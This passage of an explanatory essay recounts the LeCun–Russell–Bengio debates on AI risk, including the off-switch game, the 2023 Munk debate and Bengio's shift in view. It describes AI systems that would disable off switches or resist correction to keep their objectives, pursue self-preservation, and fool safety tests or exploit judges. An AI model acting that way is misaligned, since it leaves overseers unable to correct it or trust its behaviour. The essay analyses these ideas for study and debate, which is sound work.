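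LeCun had more faith in the second machine, one designed only to neutralise an evil superintelligent one. He wrote that, given similar computing resources, it "will win every time" because specialised machines always beat general ones. The condition about resources matters a great deal, because gaining resources is one of the subgoals that worried Russell. Specialised machines also do well at narrow tasks, but stopping a more general machine from doing whatever it might think of is a broad one.

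Bengio called these machines "defensive military robots" in his summary. Russell had answered Zador's similar proposal only with the joke about the NRA, and Bengio took him to mean that people might end up worse off, since the defensive robots would have weapons and could be misaligned themselves. LeCun objected to the word "military" and said they would be like police. Parlons Futur quotes him as saying their jurisdiction would be "strictly AI systems, not humans". Their designers would intend that limit, but Bengio was worried about machines that don't do what their designers intend.

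### Laws, children and contracts

LeCun thought people already had plenty of practice at shaping objectives. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws make theft unattractive. Societies even correct the objectives of corporations and governments, which he described as superhuman entities. He admitted that societies occasionally fail to do this, and called such failures a much more immediate existential threat than AI.

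Economists and lawyers have studied how well incentives in contracts control people, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied their findings to AI. A contract could match one person's incentives perfectly to another's wishes only if it specified what should happen in every possible situation. Nobody can write such a contract, because people can't foresee every situation, they may have no way of checking what happened, and drafting costs money.

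Yet ordinary contracts mostly work. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because she knows she would be blamed or charged for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Courts and customs fill the gaps in the worker's contract, and she can predict what they would require.

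LeCun's precedent is weaker than it looks, because laws shape human behaviour partly through the common sense that people already share about what the laws are for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed building machines that can consult human norms as the worker does, rather than concluding that alignment was hopeless. That is much more work than adding a term for vases to the objective. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to large language models and also concludes that incomplete contracts are unavoidable.

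Bengio used LeCun's comparison differently. He hoped machines could learn values instead of following hard rules, because learned values might work better in unexpected situations. He suggested a similar approach for companies, fining those that hurt the common good without breaking any particular law.

### Who was right about Facebook?

LeCun's best example was his own employer, Facebook. He said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends. In his view, objectives ought to work this way, with people noticing a bad effect and changing the target.

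Russell replied that the example "makes my point for me". Facebook stopped because it had chosen the wrong objective. Its platform wasn't superintelligent, he said, but it was extremely powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun had said that only very stupid people would give a very powerful machine a bad objective, but Facebook, a company full of clever people, had done so.

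LeCun called the story "unremarkable". Side effects appear, and people take measures to correct them.

The public record supports LeCun's claim that Facebook changed course. Fortune (2018) quoted Mark Zuckerberg telling users in January 2018 that he was changing the goal he gave his product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Nieman Lab also quoted him as saying the company's changes had cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day.

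Later events make the correction look less complete. In March 2026, a jury reached a $6 million verdict against Meta (Facebook's parent company) and Google for harming a teenager's mental health, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. That August, Meta went on trial against several states, whose attorneys general claimed that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive for young users, according to Revell's *Meta heads to trial over alleged social media addiction, risks to children* (2026). It then settled with states for $17 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A settlement doesn't prove the allegations, and they cover much more than how Facebook ranks posts. But these events suggest that changing a target doesn't necessarily end the harm.

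Russell was right on the narrow point that competent people had given a powerful system, Facebook's ranking software, a bad objective. But the software never resisted being changed, so the case is not evidence about whether a more capable system would. The obstacles to changing Facebook's software were people and money, as Russell recognised when he said that nobody could switch the platform off because it belonged to a company built to maximise profit.

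### Were oil companies "explicitly designed" to be a threat?

LeCun wrote that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since many people consider it an existential threat or close to one. People designed fossil-fuel companies to make a profit, not to endanger humanity, and damage to the atmosphere didn't count against that profit.

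Economists call such damage an externality, and Russell said their point was essentially the same as his. Governments can measure pollution and tax it, which in effect adds the missing term to the objective. Russell thought this would be far harder for a system that manipulates people's preferences, because nobody knows how to measure the harm.

He also said that the companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and had campaigned successfully against attempts to stop them, even though they lost the academic argument. He had just come from a meeting where experts thought it too dangerous even to develop ways of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. They worried more that the companies would use the technology as an excuse to keep burning carbon than that it would go wrong.

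Oil companies are a better example for Russell than Facebook, because they fought people trying to correct their incentives. The example counts against LeCun's claim about explicit design, provided you accept that climate change is a threat on that scale. It is weaker evidence about machines, because oil companies consist of people who vote, lobby and hire lawyers, and no engineer can edit a company's objective directly. LeCun replied in general terms that laws and incentives must be modifiable, but didn't discuss the oil companies' success in blocking such changes.

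### Russell's alternative: a machine that isn't sure what people want

Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article drawn from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he calls giving machines a fixed objective the "standard model" of AI and says that people must replace it because it is "simply bad engineering". Instead of better penalties, he proposes a machine that tries to do what people want but is uncertain what that is.

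Russell mentioned the idea only briefly in the thread, but he and his colleagues had already worked it out in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose the plan is to clear out the garage. The robot estimates an 80% chance that this is worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, because the boxes might contain family photographs.

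- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it asks and waits, a sensible owner will allow the plan only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The robot does best to wait for the owner's decision, because the owner would switch it off only to prevent a mistake. In Russell's coffee example, the shutdown happened by chance and gave the robot no information about whether people wanted the coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that kind of shutdown to a lightning strike. When the owner's decision carries information, the robot has a reason to keep the off switch working.

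Owners make mistakes, though. If this one decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e* and remains the best choice as long as *e* is less than a third. But if the robot is certain the plan is good, waiting can only lose value, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if the owner is wrong only once in a thousand times.

People sometimes wouldn't want a machine to let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a machine more capable than its owners might treat them like the toddler. As it learned what they wanted, it would also become less uncertain and have less reason to defer to them.

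Russell and other colleagues later found another weakness. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that helps someone delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code was written for. Running the old code on the new system is a small nuisance, but running the new code on the old system crashes the computer. The pair's expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks first, and 1.75 if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code.

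Even a helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user sometimes does best by acting without permission. In the example this benefits the user, but the user can't tell such an assistant from one that ignores people for worse reasons. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less.

Unlike a penalty for violence, uncertainty therefore gives a machine a reason to accept correction. The strength of that reason depends on what the machine and people each know, and on how well people judge. Bengio told LeCun that he liked Russell's approach because a machine that was unsure of the consequences could "stay the conservative course". LeCun never discussed the approach in the thread.

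### Bengio's own worries

Bengio summed up both sides and also gave his own view, which was cautious at the time. He wrote that it wasn't clear people could solve value misalignment, but that it seemed reasonable to think they would be able to in the future. He thought machines might eventually be able to defeat human attempts to set their objectives, but "probably not in the near future".

He was guessing when he suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and neither man adopted the number. Whether 99.9% is good enough depends on what failure would mean. An engineer would be delighted with it for most products. But if failure meant human extinction, a 0.1% chance of it would mean an expected loss of about 7.7 million lives, based on the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019.

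Bengio also worried that someone might release a dangerous AI even if people knew how to make a safe one. This worry was more about greed for power than stupidity. He pointed out that the danger didn't require superintelligence, since companies had already lied to sell cigarettes and oil, and AI could give more power to a single person or organisation. He concluded that no person, company or AI should have too much power.

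LeCun commented on the summary but didn't address Bengio's concern about misuse. He repeated that societies had been designing objectives for superhuman entities for millennia, and insisted on the difference between police and soldiers. He added that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels", but Bengio's concern about misuse didn't depend on such a machine.

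### Could another AI set the objective?

Bengio said that future AI systems might foil people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that people who could build such systems could also build equally powerful ones to set the objectives, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs".

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces fakes, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real examples. The generator learns to produce whatever the discriminator classifies as real, so the discriminator in effect supplies the generator's objective. Bengio co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced GANs.

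Bengio answered that learned judges of this kind "tend to be biased", and gave another example from *actor-critic* methods, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic learns to predict how much reward will follow. He said that engineers use the critic as a baseline, not as the objective. If the critic predicts a reward of 7 and the actor earns 9, training strengthens that action according to the difference of 2. A bad prediction makes learning noisier, but the actual reward still determines what the actor learns on average.

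If the critic's score became the objective, its mistakes would become part of the objective too. A system that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will tend to find the ones that the critic overrates. Bengio said that something similar happens in a GAN if the discriminator stops learning. The generator then settles on a single kind of output, such as the one face that the discriminator scores highest, unless the designers also reward variety.

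Bengio's description of critics was a little too general, because by 2019 some popular methods, such as deep deterministic policy gradient, trained the actor to raise the critic's score. But these methods kept correcting the critic with new rewards, so they don't answer his objection. A discriminator can likewise keep improving because it has a supply of real faces to compare with the fakes. An AI that set moral objectives would need a supply of correct moral judgements, including some about situations nobody had yet encountered.

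Someone would also have to set the objective of the AI that sets the objectives. LeCun's idea might still help, since judging a plan can be easier than making one, but the judge would then have to be aligned. Bengio said that there was much more research to do on this problem and that it wasn't too early to start, but he didn't say that it was impossible to solve. LeCun didn't reply to the technical point.

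### What was left unanswered?

Near the end, LeCun said he thought they might all agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objective functions and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they might also agree that there should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children.

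The two sides now agreed on a good deal. LeCun had started by saying that simple terms in the objective would prevent the problems, but he now said that no one could foresee all of them. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing systems with "badly-designed and (somehow) un-modifiable objectives" that were powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence.

The word "somehow" leaves open the main question, which is whether a machine would let its handlers change its objective. Omohundro had answered it eleven years earlier, when he predicted that a machine nobody had carefully designed would, among other things, try to preserve its own objective. Russell's argument implied the same thing, but he never said so in the thread. LeCun never explained how the handlers would keep their ability to update the machine.

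Russell also left questions unanswered. He didn't explain how a machine would stay uncertain enough to accept correction, and he never seriously answered the proposal for a police machine. Nobody on LeCun's side answered Mallah's remark that companies would want to sell AI before it was safe enough.

In the final comment of the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio accepted LeCun's point about updating objectives but worried about the growing power of the agents that people would have to correct. He argued that with only "weak humans", a bad law or a badly chosen objective did limited, local damage. Smarter agents would find it easier to exploit gaps in laws and objectives, and each gap would do more harm, perhaps enough to threaten the whole of society. LeCun had compared AI to early jetliners, some of which lost their wings before engineers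 learned to build them better, but Bengio feared that with AI there would be little time or warning in which to learn.

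## What did the two sides say at the 2023 Munk debate?

Bengio had earlier stood between the two camps, but by June 2023 he had taken a side. On 22 June, he and LeCun debated the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, in an event hosted by the Canadian charity Munk Debates. Bengio argued for the resolution with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which in March had called for the pause. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute.

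Each speaker had six minutes to open and three to reply. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, and then closing statements. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which covers both the extinction of Earth's intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Under that definition, people could survive an existential catastrophe, such as losing control of their future to machines.

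Griffiths also interviewed all four speakers before the debate, and The Hub, a Canadian news site, published the transcripts. The speakers are often more precise in the interviews than on stage. The fullest written account of the debate is Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording that often leaves out who is speaking.

### Is AI like a turbojet?

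LeCun told Griffiths in his interview that AI safety was "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. He said nobody could explain how to make human-level AI safe yet because its architecture hadn't been invented, and he compared the question to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. On stage he added that jet engines had taken decades of hard engineering to become reliable, and that he expected AI to take the same kind of work.

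Tegmark had attacked this approach in his opening statement, before LeCun spoke. He argued that as technology becomes more powerful, its "blast radius" grows, the damage that one mistake or one malicious person can do. People can improve a weak technology by learning from accidents, but he thought this would fail with one that could wipe them out. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, in MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, complained that Tegmark never credibly explained how a large blast radius would lead to human extinction.

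LeCun said in his rebuttal that nobody would switch on a superintelligent machine and hope for the best. He said engineers would build something about as smart as a mouse, make sure it behaved properly, and only then build something smarter.

This was one of the few points on which the two sides answered each other. Invented numbers can illustrate how much LeCun's answer helps. Suppose there are ten steps from the mouse to a machine smarter than people. Each step introduces one dangerous fault, and testing has a 95% chance of catching it. The chance of catching all ten is about 60%. But a fault in an artificial mouse does little harm, and engineers can fix it later. If only the last two steps could cause irreparable damage, the chance of avoiding such damage rises to about 90%.

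Going step by step therefore removes most of the danger in this example, but the remaining 10% chance of catastrophe is still far too high. To reduce that to one in a thousand, the tests at each of the last two steps would have to catch 99.95% of faults. Engineers reached that sort of reliability with jet engines partly by studying failed engines.

LeCun's method also depends on tests of a machine's behaviour showing what it will do later. In his own interview, Bengio said a machine might need to please or fool people to achieve its goal. A machine that did this would pass the tests, so passing them would be weak evidence of safety.

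The LessWrong post *Munk Debate on AI* defends LeCun on this point, arguing that it isn't reckless to treat safety as something to test and improve step by step, and that this may be the most realistic approach. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun later repeated the comparison, likening the level of risk to that of aeroplanes, which careful engineering and regulation keep safe.

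### Would anyone build an unsafe machine?

LeCun said in the interview that if engineers couldn't make such a machine safe, "we're just not going to build it". He cited two earlier ideas that he said people had dropped because they were too dangerous: nuclear-powered cars, which people seriously considered in the 1950s, and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket. He thought only people with bad intentions would have an incentive to build dangerous machines, because customers wouldn't want them.

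Orion is a less comforting precedent than he suggested. The rocket was to be propelled by a series of nuclear explosions, which a 1963 treaty banned in the atmosphere and in space, so governments as well as sensible engineers helped stop it. It also had one main customer, the American government, whereas many companies and countries want capable AI.

Tegmark described three ways AI could destroy humanity. A machine could pursue a goal that doesn't match ours, or a malicious person could use an obedient machine to kill. The third is competition, which requires no intent to harm. Companies that replace their workers and managers with AI beat companies that don't, and armies with AI generals beat armies with human ones, so people gradually hand over control through decisions that are each sensible on their own. Each company or army has an incentive to go ahead even if everyone can foresee the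 result.

LeCun and Mitchell's side replied that AI might not make companies more competitive, and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their ability to run their own lives. Tegmark's side answered that people had moved from physical to mental work when machines became stronger than they were, but would have no other kind of work to move to if a machine were better at both.

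The calculator is a poor counterexample because it does only one small part of a person's job. The doubt about competitiveness is a better reply, but it works only while AI remains limited. That reply fits Mitchell's views, since she told Griffiths she didn't expect AI to replace every aspect of people's work in the near future. It fits LeCun's less well because he expected machines to surpass human intelligence eventually.

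The speakers were closer on regulation. Tegmark wanted AI companies to prove that a powerful system was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine. Bengio pointed out that fossil-fuel companies had hidden the damage they did, and he wanted governments to bring what companies seek into line with what society needs. The other side answered that public safety already required testing and certification, as with automated driving systems. But if safety depends on regulators, LeCun's claim that "we" won't build an unsafe machine holds only if "we" includes governments and they act in time.

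### Subservient machines

Bengio explained the danger most clearly in his interview, when Griffiths asked why a machine would want to harm anyone. He said self-preservation is a very useful subgoal for "almost any goal", and that to survive, a machine may need to control its environment, which includes people. His "almost any" was more careful than Russell's "any", which is wrong for a machine whose only goal is to switch itself off. On stage, Bengio warned that people could end up at the mercy of machines with self-preservation goals.

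LeCun replied that engineers would make machines subservient, with no desire to dominate. He repeated his 2019 example of orangutans, contrasting them with baboons and chimpanzees, and said that the people who want to be leaders aren't generally the smartest. He said designers would have to give machines goals that match the common good, much as societies do with laws.

LeCun was again answering a claim about subgoals with a claim about drives. Even a task such as "serve people" can be easier to finish if nobody interferes, so he needed to show that designers could make a machine accept correction that gets in the way of its task. His proposed design was supposed to do that, but he told Griffiths that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works".

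Karl von Wendt (2023), who describes himself as heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark's side, thought in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that they could have pressed this point harder. He suggested that they should have explained instrumental goals at the start and returned to them whenever LeCun or Mitchell said that a machine would have no reason to do harm.

### Wouldn't a clever machine know what we meant?

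Bengio also argued that people find it very hard to tell a machine what they intend. "We can write something, but there's going to be a mismatch," he told Griffiths, citing economics and more than a decade of research on reinforcement learning and AI safety. The mismatch could grow as the machine pursued what people had written.

Mitchell attacked this on stage, in remarks that iNFOnews' *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI* quotes from the Canadian Press. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than people in all respects that lacked "any common sense understanding of humans". If people asked a machine that smart to fix climate change, she argued, it would know that they didn't want it to do so by exterminating them. She added that nobody would give "unchecked autonomy and resources" to a machine too stupid to know this.

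Her argument works well against stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple order, but not against a machine that understands the order and pursues something else. A con man understands exactly what his victim wants, and that makes him more dangerous. Bengio's argument depends on which objective the machine acts on, and knowing what people want doesn't by itself make that the machine's objective.

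A commenter on von Wendt's post thought Bengio and Tegmark had missed the chance to say this. Their side did make a closely related point when the discussion turned to whether more intelligence is a good thing. They said that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse, and that it was naive to expect a smarter AI to care about people. But they were answering LeCun's optimism about intelligence, and they left Mitchell's argument about common sense largely unanswered.

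Mitchell also denied that existing systems had any goals. In her interview she disputed a famous story about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to news reports, it had hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, and had lied to the worker about having poor eyesight. Mitchell had looked into the story and found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or use the web. A person had typed everything in and had suggested using a TaskRabbit worker.

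At the debate, one speaker warned that apparent deception by AI often comes from what people have prompted it to do. Another pointed out that people can put a chatbot with no goals of its own inside a second program, a "wrapper", that supplies goals they have chosen, and that deception may then be a useful subgoal.

Both speakers could be right. Mitchell's correction is a good reason not to treat that story as evidence of a scheming machine. But if anyone can turn a chatbot into an agentic system by adding a short wrapper program, its makers' decision not to give it goals won't protect people for long.

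### Would the good guys have better AI?

LeCun accepted that bad people would use AI, but said there were "many more good guys", who would have more powerful AI. In the interview he said they were also better funded. He gave the example of social media companies such as Meta, which use AI to find and remove hate speech and terrorist propaganda. On stage, the con side added that AI systems were removing a growing share of such content automatically, and that the conspiracy movement QAnon had done great damage through misinformation without using AI.

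Bengio thought it "almost certain" that somebody with malicious intentions or a poor understanding of AI would give a powerful machine dangerous instructions. "There will be people who act in strange ways," he told the audience. He was especially worried about open-source AI, which anyone can download and change.

The share of attacks that defenders stop matters more here than the number of good people. If defenders stop 99% of hate speech, which is LeCun's example, they have done very well, because the remaining 1% does limited harm. But if there are 100 attempts to start a deadly pandemic, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and the attackers need only one success.

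When someone suggested that the attacker may have the advantage, a speaker replied that this is sometimes true, but that there is no reason to assume it always holds for AI. That is fair, but it gives no reason to assume that defenders will have the advantage where it matters most.

Mitchell made a better argument for the defence. Terrorists could already find instructions for terrible weapons online, she said, but a devastating attack would have to get through every layer of protection that society's institutions and technologies provide. If an attacker has a 10% chance of passing each of five layers, for example, the chance of passing all five is one in 100,000. If AI raises the chance at each layer to 30%, the total rises to about one in 400. Her conclusion holds only if AI doesn't help attackers with several layers at once. She did tell Griffiths that bad actors were the only plausible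 danger among those the other side put forward.

LeCun's defence was also in tension with his proposal that future AI be open, like Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing to it and checking it. He predicted a new "renaissance" and "enlightenment". If the best AI is open, attackers can use it too, so defenders would need an advantage in computing power, numbers or organisation rather than a better model. They would also need to control their own AI, the difficulty Bengio had raised in 2019 about LeCun's police machines.

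LeCun still firmly defends open-source AI. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told an audience at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", and compared resistance to LLMs with how the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisted the printing press. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reproduces a speech in which LeCun made a similar case at a United Nations event.

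### The five-year bet

LeCun was confident at the Munk debate, but in the interview he called the AI that people were using, autoregressive LLMs, "intrinsically unsafe". An autoregressive model writes one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece based on everything before it. He didn't believe that making these models bigger would produce human-level intelligence, but he said that if it did, the result would be unsafe too. He bet that autoregressive LLMs would disappear within five years because people would replace them with systems that were easier to control and could reason and plan.

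The five years run out in June 2028. In late 2026, LLMs are still the dominant kind of AI, and LeCun himself complained at VivaTech of an AI "monoculture". His prediction could still come true, but the field would have to change very quickly.

LeCun has also extended his timeline. Digital Watch's *Debating Technology* (2025) reports that at Davos in January 2025 he expected more advanced systems to replace LLMs within three to five years, or by January 2030 at the latest. In the World Economic Forum transcript of that session, he said that the new techniques he was working on at Meta for predicting what happens next in a video might take a few years to work.

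Later developments have weakened part of LeCun's case against LLMs. He told Griffiths that they couldn't plan and suggested that their replacements might reason. Later, according to Digital Watch, he criticised them for using a fixed amount of computation for every response and for being unable to think for long about a hard problem. Since 2024, companies have trained LLMs to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they spend more computation on harder questions. These models are still autoregressive, so companies have added abilities to the existing design that LeCun expected to come from a replacement.

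The bet matters for the argument about safety because the speakers were discussing different systems. LeCun was promising that a design not yet built would be safe, and he agreed with his opponents that a human-level LLM would not be. His optimism may prove justified if that design arrives before LLMs reach human level, but if LLMs get there first, his own view gives people good reason to worry.

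### Were they answering the same question?

Tegmark said that he and Bengio were "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", while LeCun called the risk "negligible". As *Munk Debate on AI* points out, these statements don't contradict each other. A risk of one in 100 million is both above zero and negligible.

The debaters still disagreed widely about the size of the risk. According to von Wendt, LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt summarizes Tegmark's estimate of the risk from AI as above 10%, at least ten million times higher. Mitchell declined to give a number.

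Von Wendt at first attributed a 10 to 50% estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe to Bengio as well. Bengio corrected this in the comments. The figure was for the chance of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands he had asked for among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

LeCun and Bengio also disagreed about whether an estimate of the risk should include the work people would do to prevent a disaster. LeCun thought the risk was negligible because engineers would do that work. Bengio replied that by proposing solutions, LeCun had admitted "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". But LeCun had never claimed that AI would be safe without any effort. Aircraft would be lethal without safety engineers, and people still reasonably call flying safe. The analogy holds only if the engineers also succeed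 with AI, which again depends on whether AI is enough like a turbojet.

LeCun thought superhuman AI was coming and would be safe, while his partner, Mitchell, thought it was too remote to take seriously. She said that researchers had been wrongly predicting it since the 1950s, and that human intelligence was adapted to human bodies, needs and societies in ways a machine couldn't learn from text. In his interview before the debate, Bengio told Griffiths that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because people had done so little about climate change in several decades. That is a strong argument against Mitchell's position on timing, but it has no bearing on LeCun's claim about safety.

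Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms such as bias and disinformation. This argument about priorities assumes that the risk of extinction is tiny, which was the point in dispute. *Munk Debate on AI* suggested that a better resolution would have asked whether to slow down AI research or whether to publish the most advanced models as open source, since LeCun and Bengio disagreed about both.

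### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The electronic voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths tried a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being, and told ticket holders to expect a ballot by email.

Von Wendt found the first figures to appear afterwards, 61% to 39%, at the end of the video. The organisers later published a corrected tally of 64% to 36%, according to a comment on von Wendt's post. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a 3% swing and a win for the con team, which matches the corrected figures. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a 4% gain, a difference probably due to rounding.

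LeCun and Mitchell therefore won under the rules, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. The result is weak evidence that they argued better. Nobody has said how many people returned the email ballot, and those who did may not have been typical. Even with 500 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would have been about four points, more than the swing.

If about 9% of the people on each side had changed their minds, the pro side, which started with more supporters, would have lost six points and gained three. That would account for the whole swing without either team having been more persuasive. The organisers' notice, Munk Debates (2023), was wrong to conclude that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, because a net change of three points can result from many more people switching in both directions.

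After the debate that evening, Bengio said he would redirect his research towards AI safety or towards applications that were not dangerous, such as healthcare and the environment, according to iNFOnews.

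## Why did Bengio change his mind, and why did LeCun not?

Bengio knew the argument about misalignment for years before he acted on it. He read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, and in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* he says he understood its argument intellectually. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and in the 2019 thread he said there were reasons to believe that superintelligent machines were "not for tomorrow". The systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to make neural networks reason deliberately.

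When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two, he had concluded that AI had largely mastered language, which he had not expected at all. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning, and he thought OpenAI had probably achieved this with more computing power and data rather than any new principle. He had also spent over two years working on his own method that might close the remaining gap. By August 2023, he estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

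Two months earlier, Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* had given the same range as a 95% interval for superhuman AI. His previous estimate had been 20 to 100 years. His use of the same numbers for two different milestones suggests a rough guess. He later gave a similar estimate for catastrophic harms, putting them "three to 10 or 20 years" away, according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*.

### Did the argument change, or only the date?

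A formula in the FAQ helps to separate the two. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if they do, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if they do, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of self-preservation.
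- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The chance of catastrophe is then roughly

*A* × (1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)) × (1 − *D*).

Only *A* is about timing. Suppose someone puts *B* and *C* at 50% each and *D* at 80% (invented figures). If *A* is 2%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.4%. If ChatGPT persuades that person to raise *A* to 50%, the chance becomes 10%, which is 25 times as high, although nothing else in the argument has changed.

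Bengio changed his mind mostly because he no longer expected there to be plenty of time to solve the problem. In 2019 he was cautiously hopeful that people would solve value misalignment. That hope is compatible with his 2023 statement that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

The formula also shows why the same news needn't have alarmed LeCun. Someone who agrees that *B* is 50% but puts *C* at 1% and *D* at 99% gets a chance of about 0.5%, even if superhuman AI is certain to arrive within the decade. LeCun expected engineers to keep *C* low and the good guys' AI to keep *D* high, so he had two reasons for calm that didn't depend on when superhuman AI would arrive.

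Bengio set out the argument more fully in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (May 2023) than he had in 2019. He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so human-level AI is possible. A computer that learned as well as a person would outdo people, because it could copy itself and pool what the copies learned. Engineers already train systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals too. If its goals didn't protect human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm.

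LeCun accepts the first half of this argument, since he also expects machines to surpass people. In the second half, Bengio concludes only that such a machine *could* be built and *could* do harm, as he acknowledges in his replies to objections. He thought that was enough to justify caution and suggested a ban on giving autonomy and agency to systems more powerful than GPT-4. By late 2026, companies were routinely selling such systems.

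Bengio's views on sharing knowledge changed more than his views on instrumental goals. In his August 2023 essay, he writes that before 2023 he had never considered that some code should not be available to everyone. He then saw how easily people could repurpose a harmless chatbot. A program called Auto-GPT already made ChatGPT pursue goals on the internet, and a small amount of extra training could turn a model to malicious uses. He had worried in 2019 that someone might release a dangerous AI, and by August 2023 he could describe how an ordinary programmer might do it.

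### The same timeline, and opposite conclusions

In an October 2023 Facebook post, LeCun urged AI scientists who trusted the technology, whom he called the "silent majority", to speak up. According to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*, Bengio replied that people still didn't understand how to design safe, powerful AI, and that far more money should go into finding out. LeCun answered that plenty of money was already going into that work, and that people should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes.

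LeCun's reply about money doesn't answer Bengio, because spending on a problem doesn't show that anyone has solved it. His advice about design is sensible, but Bengio was saying that nobody had such a design.

Bengio also compared giving away powerful AI to handing out dangerous weapons, and LeCun objected that AI is meant to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm. But people don't always use a tool as its makers intended. Bengio later gave the example of an openly released model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could take the model back.

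On 2 November, Bengio told Business Insider, in *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023), that LeCun had agreed human-level AI might take "a few years to a few decades". Bengio said he completely agreed with that timeline. He objected that LeCun was claiming there was no problem, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows".

If Bengio reported LeCun's view correctly, the two men disagreed less about the date than about what to do without knowing it. Bengio had borrowed a story about this from the researcher Allan Dafoe. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%, and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Fermi's caution makes sense when a scientist is deciding what to assert, but Szilard's is better suited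 to deciding what to prepare for.

### Which of LeCun's arguments did Bengio answer in 2024?

In July 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio went through a dozen or so objections. He mentioned his many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun" but didn't say which objections were LeCun's. At least four matched things LeCun had said.

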